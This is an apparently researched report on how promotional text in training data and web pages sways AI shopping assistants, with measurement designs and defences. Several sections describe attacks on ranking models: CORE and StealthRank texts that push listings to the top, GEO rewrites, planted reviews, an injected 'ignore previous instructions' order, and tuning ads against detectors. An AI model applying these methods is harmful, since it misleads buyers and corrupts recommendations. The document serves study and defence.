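No study has run all three tests on the same brands and models, so this remains an inference. If it is right, a new vacuum maker's main difficulty is getting the model to learn its brand at all. For an established maker, being mentioned in text that gives advice may matter more than being mentioned more often.

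### The unknown share of promotion

None of these studies separates the effect of promotional text in the training data from the effects of reviews, news or product quality. A model might pick Brooks because running specialists praise it, because Brooks pays for favourable articles, or because the shoes are good and many people have written about them. Mozafari and colleagues counted every mention of a product, so a complaint counted as much as an advertisement.

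The weak result for advertising spending in the study by Malthouse and colleagues doesn't settle the question either. Graf's team found that crawlers miss automated web advertisements, so much of that spending probably leaves no text for a model to learn from. The jump in recommendations for L.L.Bean when a request used its marketing language may come from promotional text in the training data, but independent reviewers may also describe the jackets in the same terms.

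Mozafari and colleagues indexed the training corpus of two OLMo models that Parikh traced, so researchers could sort its passages about Nike and Brooks into company pages, sponsored articles, independent reviews, news and forum posts, and check which type best predicts the models' recommendations. Even then, the quality of the shoes could explain both the praise and the recommendations. To measure the effect of promotion itself, researchers would have to train the same model twice, once with the promotional pages and once with other text in their place.

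## Telling promotional influence from evidence of quality

The logic of training a model with and without promotional pages also gives a definition that researchers can test on a finished assistant. Promotional influence is the change in a recommendation when promotional text changes and the product's relevant attributes stay fixed:

influence = P(recommend | a, t₁) − P(recommend | a, t₀)

Here t₁ is the promotional text, t₀ is a plain text, and a stands for the attributes that matter to the buyer, such as noise level, price and warranty.

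The definition is easiest to apply when both texts give the same information. In October 2026, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo) tested GPT-4o on pairs of headphones with the same price, rating and specifications. One listing added that 9 out of 10 buyers keep the product, and the other that 1 out of 10 returns it. GPT-4o chose the first in 72% of trials, and still chose it at least half the time until it cost 22.3% more. Both sentences describe the same return rate, so the wording accounts for the whole premium. Replacing a percentage with a fraction made no difference.

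Adding a true fact that was missing from the text, such as a vacuum's noise level, fits the definition poorly. An assistant should respond to the new fact, but the vacuum hasn't changed, so any gain counts as promotional influence under the formula. If a instead means the attributes the model can see, the new fact changes both a and t, and the formula no longer applies. The claim "chosen by over 10,000 customers" has the same problem, and Buecheler and colleagues accept that their measurements for such claims mix the effects of information and presentation.

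A third text can separate the two. Let t_f state the new fact as plainly as possible. Then

total change = [P(t₁) − P(t_f)] + [P(t_f) − P(t₀)]

The left bracket is the effect of wording, and the right bracket is the effect of information. This split works well for a noise level but less well for a sales figure, because people disagree about how much a product's popularity should count.

### The case for favouring known brands

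A brand name can also be evidence. Monaco and colleagues, who call the preference for known brands a bias, acknowledge that established brands often come with more trust, better quality control and more satisfied customers. Spelled out, the argument that this preference is no bias runs as follows:

1. Popular brands make better products on average.
2. Buyers value known reliability, because a bad purchase is costly.
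3. An assistant can't try the product, so it should use whatever predicts the buyer's satisfaction.
4. It should therefore favour popular brands.

There is some evidence for the claim about average quality. *The effects of expert quality evaluations versus brand name on price premiums* used Consumer Reports ratings to compare national brands with shops' own brands. The national brands were at least as good on average in 56 of 78 product categories. But the analysis predicts that a national brand would cost 37% more than a shop's brand of the same quality. An assistant that chose by name alone would usually pick from the group that was at least as good on average, but it would often make the buyer overpay. The comparison is imperfect because a large supermarket's own brand can also be very popular.

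Sellers partly buy their popularity through advertising. This would not matter if advertising were itself a sign of quality. The economist Phillip Nelson argued in the 1970s that it is, because when buyers can't judge quality before they buy, only a firm with a good product would find heavy advertising worthwhile.

Studies have found little evidence that heavily advertised products are better. Gilligan and Holmes (1979), in *Advertising Expenditure and Product Quality*, found that a heavily advertised product was just as likely to be poor as any other, though they did not consider their results conclusive. *Brands' quality levels, prices, and advertising outlays* (1996) compared quality ratings with advertising for nearly 200 products, and the median correlation was around zero. Theoretical models differ on whether the firm with the better product advertises more. In the model of *Raising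 Awareness and Signaling Quality to Uninformed Consumers*, where advertising also tells people that the product exists, that firm spends less.

Hollenbeck, Moorthy and Proserpio (2019), in *Advertising strategy in the presence of reviews*, tested whether the ratings travellers see affect how much hotels advertise. TripAdvisor rounds a hotel's average rating to the nearest half star, so a hotel with 3.24 shows 3 stars and one with 3.25 shows 3.5, even though guests like the two about equally. In data from 2002 to 2015, hotels just above such a threshold spent less on advertising than hotels just below it. Since the hotels being compared are equally good, the difference means that firms use advertising to make up for a rating that looks poor, not that advertisers run worse hotels. Heavy advertising is therefore a doubtful sign of quality.

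Known reliability is a better reason to favour a brand, but it can count twice. Suppose an assistant sees a product's own rating as well as its brand. A standard way to combine them is

estimate = (k·m + n·r) / (k + n)

where m is the typical rating of the brand's products, r the average rating of this product, n the number of buyers who rated it, and k the number of ratings that the brand's reputation is worth. If k is 50 and n is 5,000, the brand should get about 1% of the weight. A model that still gives a familiar name a large bonus is counting satisfied customers once in the rating and again in the name. The name deserves extra weight only if it predicts something the listing leaves out, such as whether the motor lasts or the company honours its warranty.

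A model that always picks the known brand isn't necessarily double counting. When two products are otherwise identical, a model that considers one of them better by a hundredth of a star may pick it every time. Chu and Hou therefore describe the brand as a tiebreaker. It is more informative to measure how often a familiar name beats a product that fits the request better.

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, October 2026) studied this for shops and other websites rather than brands. Twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, searched the web for products, hotels and academic papers. All twelve favoured items from Walmart over items from other sites that met the same requirements, but only two favoured Target.

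The team then compared pairs in which one item met exactly one more requirement than the other, and counted the cases where a model selected only one of the two. When the models had no clear preference between the websites, they selected the worse item in a median of 19% of these cases. The median was 68% when the worse item came from a favoured website and the better one from a disfavoured website, and 2% in the reverse case.

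The 68% probably overstates the effect of the website's name. The team inferred the preferences from the same runs, so a site whose items were attractive for some unmeasured reason would count as favoured and also win more of these comparisons. But in a separate test, putting a favoured site's name on the same text raised its selection rate for every model and in all three domains. Song and colleagues also created a preference by training a model on DPO data in which one source supplied the better item more often. Double counting could arise this way if the model keeps giving weight to a source that once predicted the better item, even when the requirements are visible.

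A buyer who chooses a familiar vacuum may be acting sensibly, but if every assistant recommends it, a new maker gets too few customers to earn a reputation. Later models then train on text that hardly mentions the new maker. This harms competition and future buyers, even if no individual recommendation was a mistake.

The argument still supports a modest preference for popular brands that shrinks as the assistant learns more about the buyer. Models behave somewhat like this. When Monaco and colleagues added three sentences about the buyer's circumstances to a question, the advantage of popular brands fell by 9% to 18%, though the drop for one of the three descriptions could be due to chance. Models seem to use popularity to make up for some of the information a request lacks.

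### When good pages and optimized pages look alike

Careful writers include statistics and cite sources, so it is reasonable for a model to favour pages that do. But Li and colleagues point out that rewriting pages for generative engine optimisation (GEO) amplifies these same features. A model's preference for pages with statistics therefore doesn't prove that someone has manipulated it, or that the products on those pages are good.

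How much a feature should count depends on a ratio:

weight of evidence = P(feature | good product) / P(feature | poor product)

As long as statistics take work to collect, they may well appear more often on pages about good products than on pages about poor ones, which puts the ratio of the two frequencies above 1. Once a rewriting tool can add statistics to any page, they become more common on pages about poor products, and the ratio falls towards 1. Statistics then stop being useful evidence of quality, even on honest pages that nobody has changed. Nelson's theory of advertising depends on the same condition, since a signal works only if sellers of poor products find it too expensive. A laboratory report that readers can look up still meets this condition, but a confident tone doesn't, because any seller can adopt one for free.

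Models do distinguish between claims, but not always in ways that make the claims hard to fake. For GPT-4o, the sentence "Recommended by audio experts" on a coffee machine offset a price difference of only 1.9%, while a recommendation from relevant experts offset 21.6%. Relevance evidently affected the model's choices, but a seller can write either sentence just as easily.

Penalizing every page that contains statistics would discard real evidence. Li and colleagues warn that this can damage answers about as much as the manipulation does. To avoid judging pages by their style, an audit can change a page's style while keeping its facts, then measure whether the recommendation changes.

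### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An assistant reads listings for two vacuums, a target and a rival, and recommends one. The rival's listing and the target's noise level, price and rating stay the same throughout. The target's listing has either a well-known brand name or an invented one, and either plain or promotional text. Each of the four combinations gets 400 runs, half with the target listed first. The table shows how often the assistant recommends the target.

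| | Plain text | Promotional text |
|---|---|---|
| Real brand | 60% | 70% |
| Invented brand | 30% | 56% |

The brand effect is the average gain from the real name, and the text effect is the average gain from the promotional wording. The interaction is the difference between what the wording adds for the real brand and what it adds for the invented one.

brand effect = [(60 − 30) + (70 − 56)] / 2 = 22 points

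text effect = [(70 − 60) + (56 − 30)] / 2 = 18 points

interaction = (70 − 60) − (56 − 30) = −16 points

A buyer can't judge how serious this effect is from percentage points. To express it as a difference in customer rating, the researchers take the vacuum with the invented brand and plain text and raise only its rating.

| Rating advantage over the rival, in stars | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
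|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 30% | 42% | 52% | 60% | 66% | 70% |

The real brand with plain text also reached 60%, so the name alone is worth 0.30 stars. The invented brand with promotional text reached 56%, halfway between the results for 0.2 and 0.3 stars, so the text alone is worth 0.25. The two together reached 70%, or 0.50 stars. The same three calculations, now in stars, give

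brand effect = [0.30 + (0.50 − 0.25)] / 2 = 0.275 stars

text effect = [0.25 + (0.50 − 0.30)] / 2 = 0.225 stars

interaction = (0.50 − 0.30) − 0.25 = −0.05 stars

The interaction is now close to zero. It looked large in percentage points because the curve flattens. The first 0.2 stars add 22 points, but the step from 0.3 to 0.5 stars adds only 10. Promotional text therefore raises the shares of unknown brands much more than those of known brands, even though its effect on the underlying preference is nearly the same for both.

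Measuring the brand effect in stars also lets us estimate how much of it is justified. If independent tests showed that this brand's vacuums last longer than others with the same rating, and buyers valued that at 0.1 stars, then 0.1 of the 0.275-star brand effect would be justified. None of the text effect would be justified, because both texts describe the same vacuum with the same facts.

Chu and Hou used this kind of conversion for their made-up clinical trial, with the rating curve coming from a separate experiment. Buecheler and colleagues instead made the text and a real attribute compete in the same trial. They raised the price of the promoted product until the model chose it only half the time:

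price equivalent = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ ½

Here S(g) is the share of trials in which the model chooses the product when it costs a fraction g more than its rival. Ranking messages by the price difference they offset can reverse a ranking based on choice shares. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose headphones with the message "Only a few left in stock" in 95% of trials, compared with 72% for the message about buyers who keep the product. But the stock message offset a price difference of only 1.6%, while the message about buyers offset 22.3%.

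A price equivalent also depends on how sensitive the model is to price. Amazon's Nova Micro chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when it cost 10% more, while GPT-4o did so 1% of the time. Nova Micro also kept choosing a product with a bestseller claim when it cost more than twice as much as its rival. The model's low sensitivity to price explains at least part of that result, so price equivalents are better for comparing texts on one model than for comparing models.

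### What each design can identify

Swapping a name or a sentence shows how the assistant treats a page it already has, but not whether it would have found the page. A swap can also leave traces of the original. When Monaco and colleagues removed all names from their product pages and asked the models whose pages they were, the models guessed correctly 38% of the time. A model might therefore rank a page lower because the new name doesn't fit the text. In their study, the mismatch lowered pages by an estimated 0.08 places, which could be chance, and pages that were easier to recognise did not show a larger brand effect.

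An assistant with search turned on doesn't always search, so comparing answers with search on and off doesn't fully separate the effects of retrieval from those of memory. In Monaco and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 searched in 98% of calls where search was available, but Gemini 3.6 Flash searched in only 44%. Gemini's "search on" answers therefore came mostly from memory, and an audit has to record whether the assistant searched for each answer.

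Missing citations are not a reliable substitute for that record. In a May 2026 test described in *From Prompt to Recommendation*, GPT-5.3 answered 16 questions from parents ten times each with search available. Its answers to four of the questions never included a citation. The model may have answered those from memory or searched without citing anything. Even a clean comparison wouldn't show how much memory contributes when search is on, because memory also influences the search.

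When Luo and Chen replaced real brands with fake ones in retrieved pages, they also removed honest evidence, so their result combines the gain from the false praise with the loss of the true praise. Adding a paragraph of false praise and leaving the rest of the page unchanged measures only the gain.

Training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved after each stage, can show when a preference appears, but only if the developer releases enough of them. Parikh also tested Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, whose developer released only the first and last checkpoints. The share for the brand that models usually pick rose from 58% to 79% between them, but without the intermediate checkpoints, it is impossible to tell at which stage. Even with a full set, finding the text responsible would require paired training runs like those of Graf's team.

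None of these designs shows whether a recommendation was good, because that takes independent product tests. In *AI told us to buy these 8 products*, Tom Morgan of the British consumer organisation Which? asked an assistant for the best products, and the results included an unsafe child car seat and a phone that no longer gets updates. The Australian group CHOICE reports in *Can you trust AI to recommend products?* that Meta AI recommended a portable cot whose mattress was too soft in CHOICE's own tests. The retailer, Kmart, disputes the finding and points to other laboratories that passed its products. CHOICE tests against a voluntary standard that is stricter than the law.

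A bad recommendation doesn't prove that promotional text influenced the assistant. When Consumer Reports asked for help choosing a car, Claude ranked unreliable vehicles ahead of more reliable ones, but it also confused model years, so outdated information may explain the ranking instead. An assistant can also be influenced by promotional text and still recommend a good product. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by changing only the promotional text and counting how often the assistant switches from a product that tested well to one that tested badly.

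### Runs, wordings and order

All of these designs compare answers that also vary by chance. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (*Don't Measure Once*, 2026) put 32 questions from Switzerland to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode daily for about eight weeks in early 2026, with some gaps. On average, 34% to 42% of the sources cited on two consecutive days appeared on both, depending on the topic. When the team repeated questions within 24 hours, the overlap was 32% to 43%. Most of the daily variation therefore seems to be random rather than caused by changes in the web or the assistant.

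An audit needs more runs when the two items most often ranked first are nearly tied. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, collected 60,000 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026, asking each of 200 questions 50 times per assistant in each of two countries. Two answers to the same question put a different item first 32% of the time. If the most frequent first item led the runner-up by at least 40 percentage points, eight runs almost always identified it, which supports the seven or eight runs that Schulte and colleagues recommend. If the lead was 10 points or less, eight runs identified it only about half the time and 25 runs about 60% of the time. A slight change in a product page is also most likely to change the leading item when the lead is small.

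Estimating an interaction takes even more runs. In the invented vacuum example, the 16-point interaction has a standard error of about 5 points with 400 independent runs per combination. With 20 runs per combination, the standard error would be about 21 points, which is larger than the interaction.

Rewording a question also changes which brands AI models recommend. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, tested GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search in May 2026. Two answers to the same question shared 50% to 61% of the brands that either recommended. The overlap was 28.8% when the question had cosmetic changes, such as "top CRM" instead of "best CRM" (software for managing customers), and 13.5% when it asked for a particular region or type of company.

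The lowest figure shouldn't count as noise, because a small British start-up may need different software from a German corporation. The 28.8% is more troubling, but the gap between repetition and rewording may be exaggerated. The team measured repetition on 50 questions and rewording on a separate set of about 20. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that differences between questions account for about two thirds of the variation in how stable answers are, so answers to the second set may have been less stable even without rewording. Jack and colleagues already have the data to settle this, because they ran every version 20 times and can compare each reworded question with repeats of itself.

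Product order can create an apparent effect of promotion or hide a real one. In the trials by Buecheler and colleagues, GPT-4o chose the first listing 56.3% of the time overall, and about 65% when the products were otherwise similar. Llama 3.1 8B chose it about 97% of the time. If the promoted product comes first in half the trials, a model that always picks the first listing will choose the promoted product 50% of the time, the same rate as if it chose between two products at random. Researchers therefore have to report the results for each position as well as the average.

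For longer lists, Song and colleagues rotated the results so that each of ten items appeared once in every position. Rotation leaves most items next to the same neighbours, so it would miss any effect of appearing right after a weak rival. Shuffling the list would reveal that effect, but it takes more runs for every item to appear in each position equally often.

More runs can't make up for too few products. Suppose an audit covers P products, with M wordings of the question for each and N runs per wording. The variance of its average effect is roughly

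σ²(products)/P + σ²(wordings)/(P·M) + σ²(runs)/(P·M·N)

where each σ² is the variance from that source. Raising N shrinks only the last term. Buecheler and colleagues ran 113,472 trials but used only six pairs of products in each of two categories. For GPT-4o, the claim that a model of headphones was a bestseller with over 10,000 customers offset a price difference of 10.0% in one pair and more than 26% in another. Further trials with the same pairs would measure each of those values more precisely, but they wouldn't show which is typical of headphones in general.

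## Detecting promotional text

An audit can swap the text on a page and see whether the recommendation changes, but an assistant answering a shopper must judge each page from the one version it sees. A detector can look for unnatural wording, such as an optimized string, for persuasive structure, meaning text that argues for a choice instead of describing a product, or for signs of common origin, meaning that one promoter is behind several pages. A fake vacuum review that is fluent and modest in tone could be detected only by its origin.

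### Unnatural wording

A perplexity filter measures how well a language model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)]

If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 30, the perplexity would be 30. The filter flags any text whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. A short string of gibberish barely raises the overall perplexity of a long product description, so *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) also describes a windowed version, which splits the text into chunks and flags it if any chunk exceeds the threshold.

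Fluent promotional text passes a perplexity filter because the filter measures only how predictable the words are, and language models write predictable advertisements. *GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 promotional methods on the same 729 items, most of them products. Optimized strings raised the perplexity of a description to between 1.6 and 9 times its original value. The most effective fluent methods all lowered it, so a filter would be more likely to flag the seller's original text.

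In a test on financial questions, *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) found that planted passages had an average perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is to a language model, of 11.4, compared with 20.1 for genuine ones. But a filter that flags unusually predictable text would also flag good writing. Flagging text with high perplexity causes false alarms too. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code and web addresses naturally have high perplexity, and a vacuum listing full of part numbers could be flagged for the same reason.

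### A detector that reads for persuasion

*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, May 2026) looks for persuasion directly. It uses a language model as a judge to score each listing on five devices known from research on marketing, propaganda and deception. The judge's instructions contrast an ordinary use of each device with a manipulative one.

| Device | Ordinary use (low score) | Manipulative use (high score) |
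|---|---|---|
| Authority | One safety certificate, plainly stated | A stack of certificates and expert endorsements |
| Social proof | A star rating and a review count | A claim that everyone is switching to the product |
| Scarcity and urgency | A delivery time | A plea to order before the last three are gone |
| Comparative claims | A neutral comparison of specifications | An attack on a named rival |
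| Guided reasoning | A description of features | Numbered steps that end in "pick this" |

The judge doesn't assess whether claims are true, so a stack of real certificates can score as high as a stack of invented ones.

Each device gets a score s between 0 and 1, and the detector combines the five scores as

S = max[Σ wⱼsⱼ, b(m)]

The weights w add up to 1, and m is the highest of the five scores. The function b(m) equals 0.5 + 0.6(m − 0.65) if m is at least 0.65, and 0 otherwise. The detector flags a listing when S reaches 0.55.

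One text in the test promoted a car engine hose with a story about trying several brands, and named rivals that had supposedly failed. The judge gave it 0.9 for guided reasoning, 0.8 for comparative claims and 0 for the rest. The weighted sum is 0.34, but b(0.9), which uses the highest score, is 0.65, so the detector flagged the text. Because the judge scores in steps of 0.1, a single device must score at least 0.8 to trigger a flag on its own. Without the rule that lets one high score trigger a flag, the detector would have found only 4% to 5% of the attacks in the main test.

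Two checks that use less compute run alongside the judge. One is a windowed perplexity filter. The other looks for inflated relevance, such as an unusual density of search terms and suggested uses, or superlatives that contradict the listing's star rating. If the judge or either check flags a listing, the system moves it to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason, which the seller can contest.

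### How well it worked

Yu and colleagues tested the detector on texts from CORE, the method that revises a listing until a model ranks it first. They used 480 Amazon product searches and 96 web searches on subjects such as health and law, nearly all with ten candidates. CORE generated one reasoning-style and one review-style text for each search, for a total of 1,152 attacks. They used the 5,754 original texts as the honest examples.

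The team set the thresholds on a separate fifth of the searches to maximise recall (the share of attacks detected) with at most 1% false positives. They dropped one component after seeing test results, but the validation results also supported dropping it.

| | Recall, reasoning style | Recall, review style |
|---|---|---|
| All searches | 89.6% | 96.2% |
| Amazon listings | 97.5% | 100% |
| General web passages | 50.0% | 77.1% |

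The detector stopped 449 of the 467 attacks that lifted their target into the top three, and its false positive rate was 1.2%. A perplexity filter alone found 2.8% of the reasoning-style texts and 5.4% of the review-style ones.

The weaker results on web passages matter because assistants read articles and forum posts as well as listings. Attacks that promoted an informational page sounded less like a sales pitch and seldom disparaged rivals. But the web passages weren't product reviews, so recall on planted vacuum reviews could be higher or lower.

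CORE's texts are also conspicuously long. Flagging every text of more than 3,437 characters found 87.2% and 80.2% of the attacks, with about the same false positive rate as the full detector. To test whether the judge was responding only to length, Yu and colleagues shortened the attacks to the length of honest listings. The judge still tended to score them higher than honest texts, but seldom high enough to trigger a flag, and the detector missed 172 of the 197 shortened attacks that succeeded. Shortened attacks put the target in the top three in 17.5% to 19% of trials, compared with 51% at full length, though Amazon targets without any attack got there only about 7% of the time.

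The test was also not very independent. Three of the four SCI-Defense authors had worked on CORE, and the judge's example of guided reasoning, a series of steps and a final verdict, resembles the text CORE generates. GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024, wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the texts. A model may recognise its own style of argument more easily. Replacing the judge with GPT-4o left 98.9% of decisions unchanged on a sample of 720 texts, but GPT-4o is from the same model family. Yu and colleagues list affiliations with the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, Amazon and TopCited.ai, and report that TopCited.ai already uses the detector in production.

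### How many flags would be right

A false positive rate of 1.2% sounds low, but honest listings probably far outnumber manipulated ones. If p is the share of listings that are manipulated, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are correct = p·r / [p·r + (1 − p)·f]

Yu and colleagues don't make this calculation. The table applies the formula to their results for a catalogue of 100,000 listings, with r at 93%, the average for the two attack styles.

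| Manipulated share of listings | Manipulated listings caught | Honest listings flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93 | 1,199 | 7% |
| 1% | 930 | 1,188 | 44% |
| 5% | 4,650 | 1,140 | 80% |
| 20% | 18,600 | 960 | 95% |

If 1% of listings are manipulated, the platform sends 1,188 honest listings to the bottom to catch 930 manipulated ones. In a search with ten honest listings, it would wrongly demote at least one about 11% of the time, assuming errors are independent. Often this would change little, because the listing wasn't near the top anyway. In a subset of 120 searches, the detector pushed 6 of 1,078 honest listings out of the top three, while paraphrasing every listing before ranking pushed out 43. But if the detector flags a small maker's only vacuum, that maker would lose its place in every search until someone reviewed the decision.

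False positives affect some sellers more than others. When Yu and colleagues removed the authority device, the false positive rate fell from 1.2% to 0.5%, and the detector still found just as many CORE attacks. More than half of the false positives therefore came from listings that relied on certificates or endorsements, some of which were presumably genuine. The team kept the device to catch invented endorsements.

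A flag can also depend on how the platform words its instructions to the judge. When the team reworded them, only 71.7% of 180 texts got the same decision in all five scorings. A seller who appeals might reasonably question why the platform relied on one particular wording.

Thresholds can fail badly on a new catalogue. Nimase and colleagues asked a different judge, Qwen2.5-14B, whether a description was meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. They set its threshold to flag 5% of the original descriptions in four datasets, but it flagged 43% of those in a fifth dataset.

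### Promotion that doesn't argue

Yu and colleagues also looked for attacks that their detector would miss. They had GPT-4o mini write six kinds of short promotional text, appended each kind to 120 Amazon listings, and left the thresholds unchanged.

| Appended text | Detected | Improved the product's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Invented endorsements | 100% | 19% |
| Invented popularity | 100% | 21% |
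| Exaggerated specifications | 31% | 19% |
| A gentle blend of several devices | 26% | 22% |
| Repeated search terms | 25% | 37% |
| A long list of possible uses | 1% | 18% |

Repeated search terms, which worked most often, mostly escaped detection. If sellers preferred the gentle blend and used it on 5% of listings, only 53% of flags would be correct by the earlier formula, down from 80%.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the most effective attacks in their study use arguments. This is true of their results, but CORE had up to five rounds of feedback from the ranking model, while each appended text was a single attempt. A list of uses might do much better after the same tuning. StealthRank's texts, which a program optimized, contain no persuasion by the judge's definition, and the judge flagged none of the 1,776 that StealthRank's creators released. The perplexity check flagged 22% of them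 and would have flagged more with a threshold set for that catalogue.

The detector also missed most of the rewrites from the original GEO paper. It caught 70% of those that added invented quotations and 13% of those that added invented sources, but only 2% to 3% of those that added statistics or an authoritative tone. To catch a made-up noise level, a detector would have to compare it with the vacuum's specifications. However, these rewrites improved the products' rank in only 11% to 16% of searches.

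The judge in GEO-Bench missed different kinds of promotional text. At a false positive rate of 6%, it flagged 74% of the rewrites that added statistics but only 10% of the authoritative ones. A list of promotional words and phrases was good at detecting the styles that the judge often missed. Rewrites that combined all the styles moved a product up by about one place in a list of ten. Removing the texts that the judge flagged left most of that gain, but removing those that the word list flagged eliminated almost all of it. Using both filters caught more rewrites but also flagged 10% of the original descriptions.

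Li and colleagues, who are developing their own defence, object that this kind of detection covers only one point in the attack chain, so a page that gets past the judge faces no further checks.

### Detectors that learn

The detectors so far apply fixed instructions or thresholds. *GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that revises its own rules. The detector keeps a written list of warning signs, and after every few mistakes a language model compares the misclassified texts and edits the list. With GPT-5 making the final decisions, it found 88% of manipulated Amazon listings for musical instruments, with 3% false positives, and 68% of manipulated Yelp listings, with 1% false positives. A perplexity filter found 1% to 2% of the manipulated listings. The detector did worst on attacks that only swapped words for synonyms.

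The team then tested the detector on an attack it had never seen, and it caught every case. This is limited evidence that the detector can catch new attacks, because the published example of this one contains rows of exclamation marks and an order to ignore previous instructions. The attack also didn't adapt to the detector. Neither did the attacks on SCI-Defense and GEO-Bench, and both papers name this as a limitation.

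### Advertisements inside answers

Other detectors analyze the assistant's answer instead of its sources. They detect native advertisements, which imitate the text around them, and could work as ad blockers on a user's device. *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024) describes a dataset of answers from Microsoft Copilot and YouChat, some with advertisements inserted by GPT-4.

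In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) used a larger successor to that dataset to test whether detectors still work when advertisers change their style. They trained detectors on the existing advertisements, then had newer models, such as GPT-5 mini, write subtler ones for the same products. The table shows the share of advertisements that four of the detectors found.

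| Detector | Familiar style | Subtle, emotional | Subtle, factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, labelling each token | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| ModernBERT, judging pairs of sentences | 97.7% | 90.2% | 80.8% |
| MiniLM, judging pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 71.2% | 62.7% |
| Random forest | 91.4% | 43.1% | 43.0% |

Training a model to mark the exact words of an advertisement made it far more robust. The random forest, which is light enough to run on almost any device, missed more than half of the subtle advertisements. Most detectors had the most trouble with advertisements that subtly listed a product's features, as good recommendations also do.

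These results apply to advertisements inserted into a finished answer. If a planted review leads an assistant to recommend a vacuum, the whole answer follows from the slanted evidence, so there is no inserted passage to find. Even the best of these detectors might miss such an answer, and Heineking and colleagues didn't test this case.

Their advertisers also changed style without consulting the detector, whereas Kim, Coelho and colleagues (2025) let the advertiser use it in *TeamCMU at Touché*. A model wrote ten versions of an answer with an advertisement, and a program kept the version that the detector rated least likely to contain one. They report that this made the advertisements significantly harder to detect, even though they had trained the detector on deliberately difficult examples. Sellers could do the same with any detector they can query. The reasons SCI-Defense gives for its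 flags would also help them, because a seller who learns that an attack on a rival triggered the flag knows which sentence to soften.

### Who paid for a page

A detector that uses only the text cannot determine who paid for it. If a customer posts an honest review of a vacuum and the maker pays another site to publish the same words, the detector has to give both pages the same score.

*Characterising and Detecting Sponsored Influencer Posts on Instagram* (2020) trained a model to recognise sponsored posts and ran it on posts that declared no sponsor. The researchers checked half of the flagged posts by hand. Of these, 81% promoted a product, 11% had been flagged by mistake, and the researchers couldn't decide about the remaining 8%. Influencers may praise a product without being paid, so some of the 81% may not be advertisements. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory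 Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (2025) reports that cues such as coupon codes are more precise, but they miss promotion that is only implied.

Evidence from outside the text can reveal more than the wording alone. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026) looked for advertisements disguised as articles by starting from 186,000 advertising links on news sites. Someone paid for each link to send readers to a page, however neutral that page sounds.

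An account's publishing history can also help reveal that a page is promotional. Tang and colleagues describe an account with three followers that had published 915 apparently promotional articles for 44 clients. A reader might mistake any one of them for an independent recommendation, but would be unlikely to do so after seeing the full list. Copied titles can link accounts to each other, but only 14% of the promotional articles they compared had a near-identical title on another account, so most would have to be linked in some other way.

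A promoter can reword an article in seconds, but hiding coordination requires more accounts and slower posting. Coordination doesn't prove payment, though, since an ordinary press release also appears on many sites under one title. Proof would have to come from contracts, invoices, or test purchases like Tang and colleagues' order of two articles.

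## Reducing the effect by filtering, reranking and training

A developer can reduce a page's influence without proving who paid for it. It can leave promotional text out of the training data, train the model to give such text less weight, rank suspect pages lower, tell the model how to read them, or remove doubtful products from the finished answer. Each step reduces the audience of some honest sellers and reviewers.

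### Filtering advertisements out of the training data

Developers of some Chinese models have filtered advertisements out of their training data for years. The 2021 paper *PanGu-α* describes a spam classifier that used 10,000 hand-picked pages as examples of junk. *Yuan 1.0* (2021) describes a classifier that sorts articles into high quality, low quality and advertisements. It removed about two terabytes of text, half of it advertisements. Reviewers found so little good text in samples of the advertisements that the team discarded the whole category. *WanJuan-CC* (2024) describes a similar filter for English web text.

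These teams filtered out advertising to get cleaner text, not to make recommendations fairer. No published study appears to have trained one model on text with the advertising filtered out and another on text with it left in, then compared the brands they recommend.

General quality filters are a poor substitute for filters that target promotional text, because they measure other qualities. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of web text by format and checked how two popular filters changed the share of each format. FineWeb-Edu scores a page's educational value, and DCLM's filter selects text that resembles a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

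| Format | Share before filtering | Share after FineWeb-Edu | Share after DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listicles | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Press releases and other news from organizations | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Spam and short advertisements | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

FineWeb-Edu cut the share of user reviews by about 90% but barely changed the share of listicles. A list of the ten quietest vacuums looks more educational than a buyer's complaint about noise. DCLM's filter removed most product pages but raised the share of comments by half, and Graf's team tested planted text in comments. The listicle category also includes pages such as travel tips, so product rankings may have been cut more or less than the category as a whole.

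The small language models in *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) target promotional text more directly, rating a document's commercial bias on five levels, from none to pure marketing. The second-highest level covers marketing articles disguised as information and heavily biased product comparisons. The team labelled more than three billion documents and found heavy or pure marketing even in the "high" quality tier of Nemotron-CC, a widely used training corpus.

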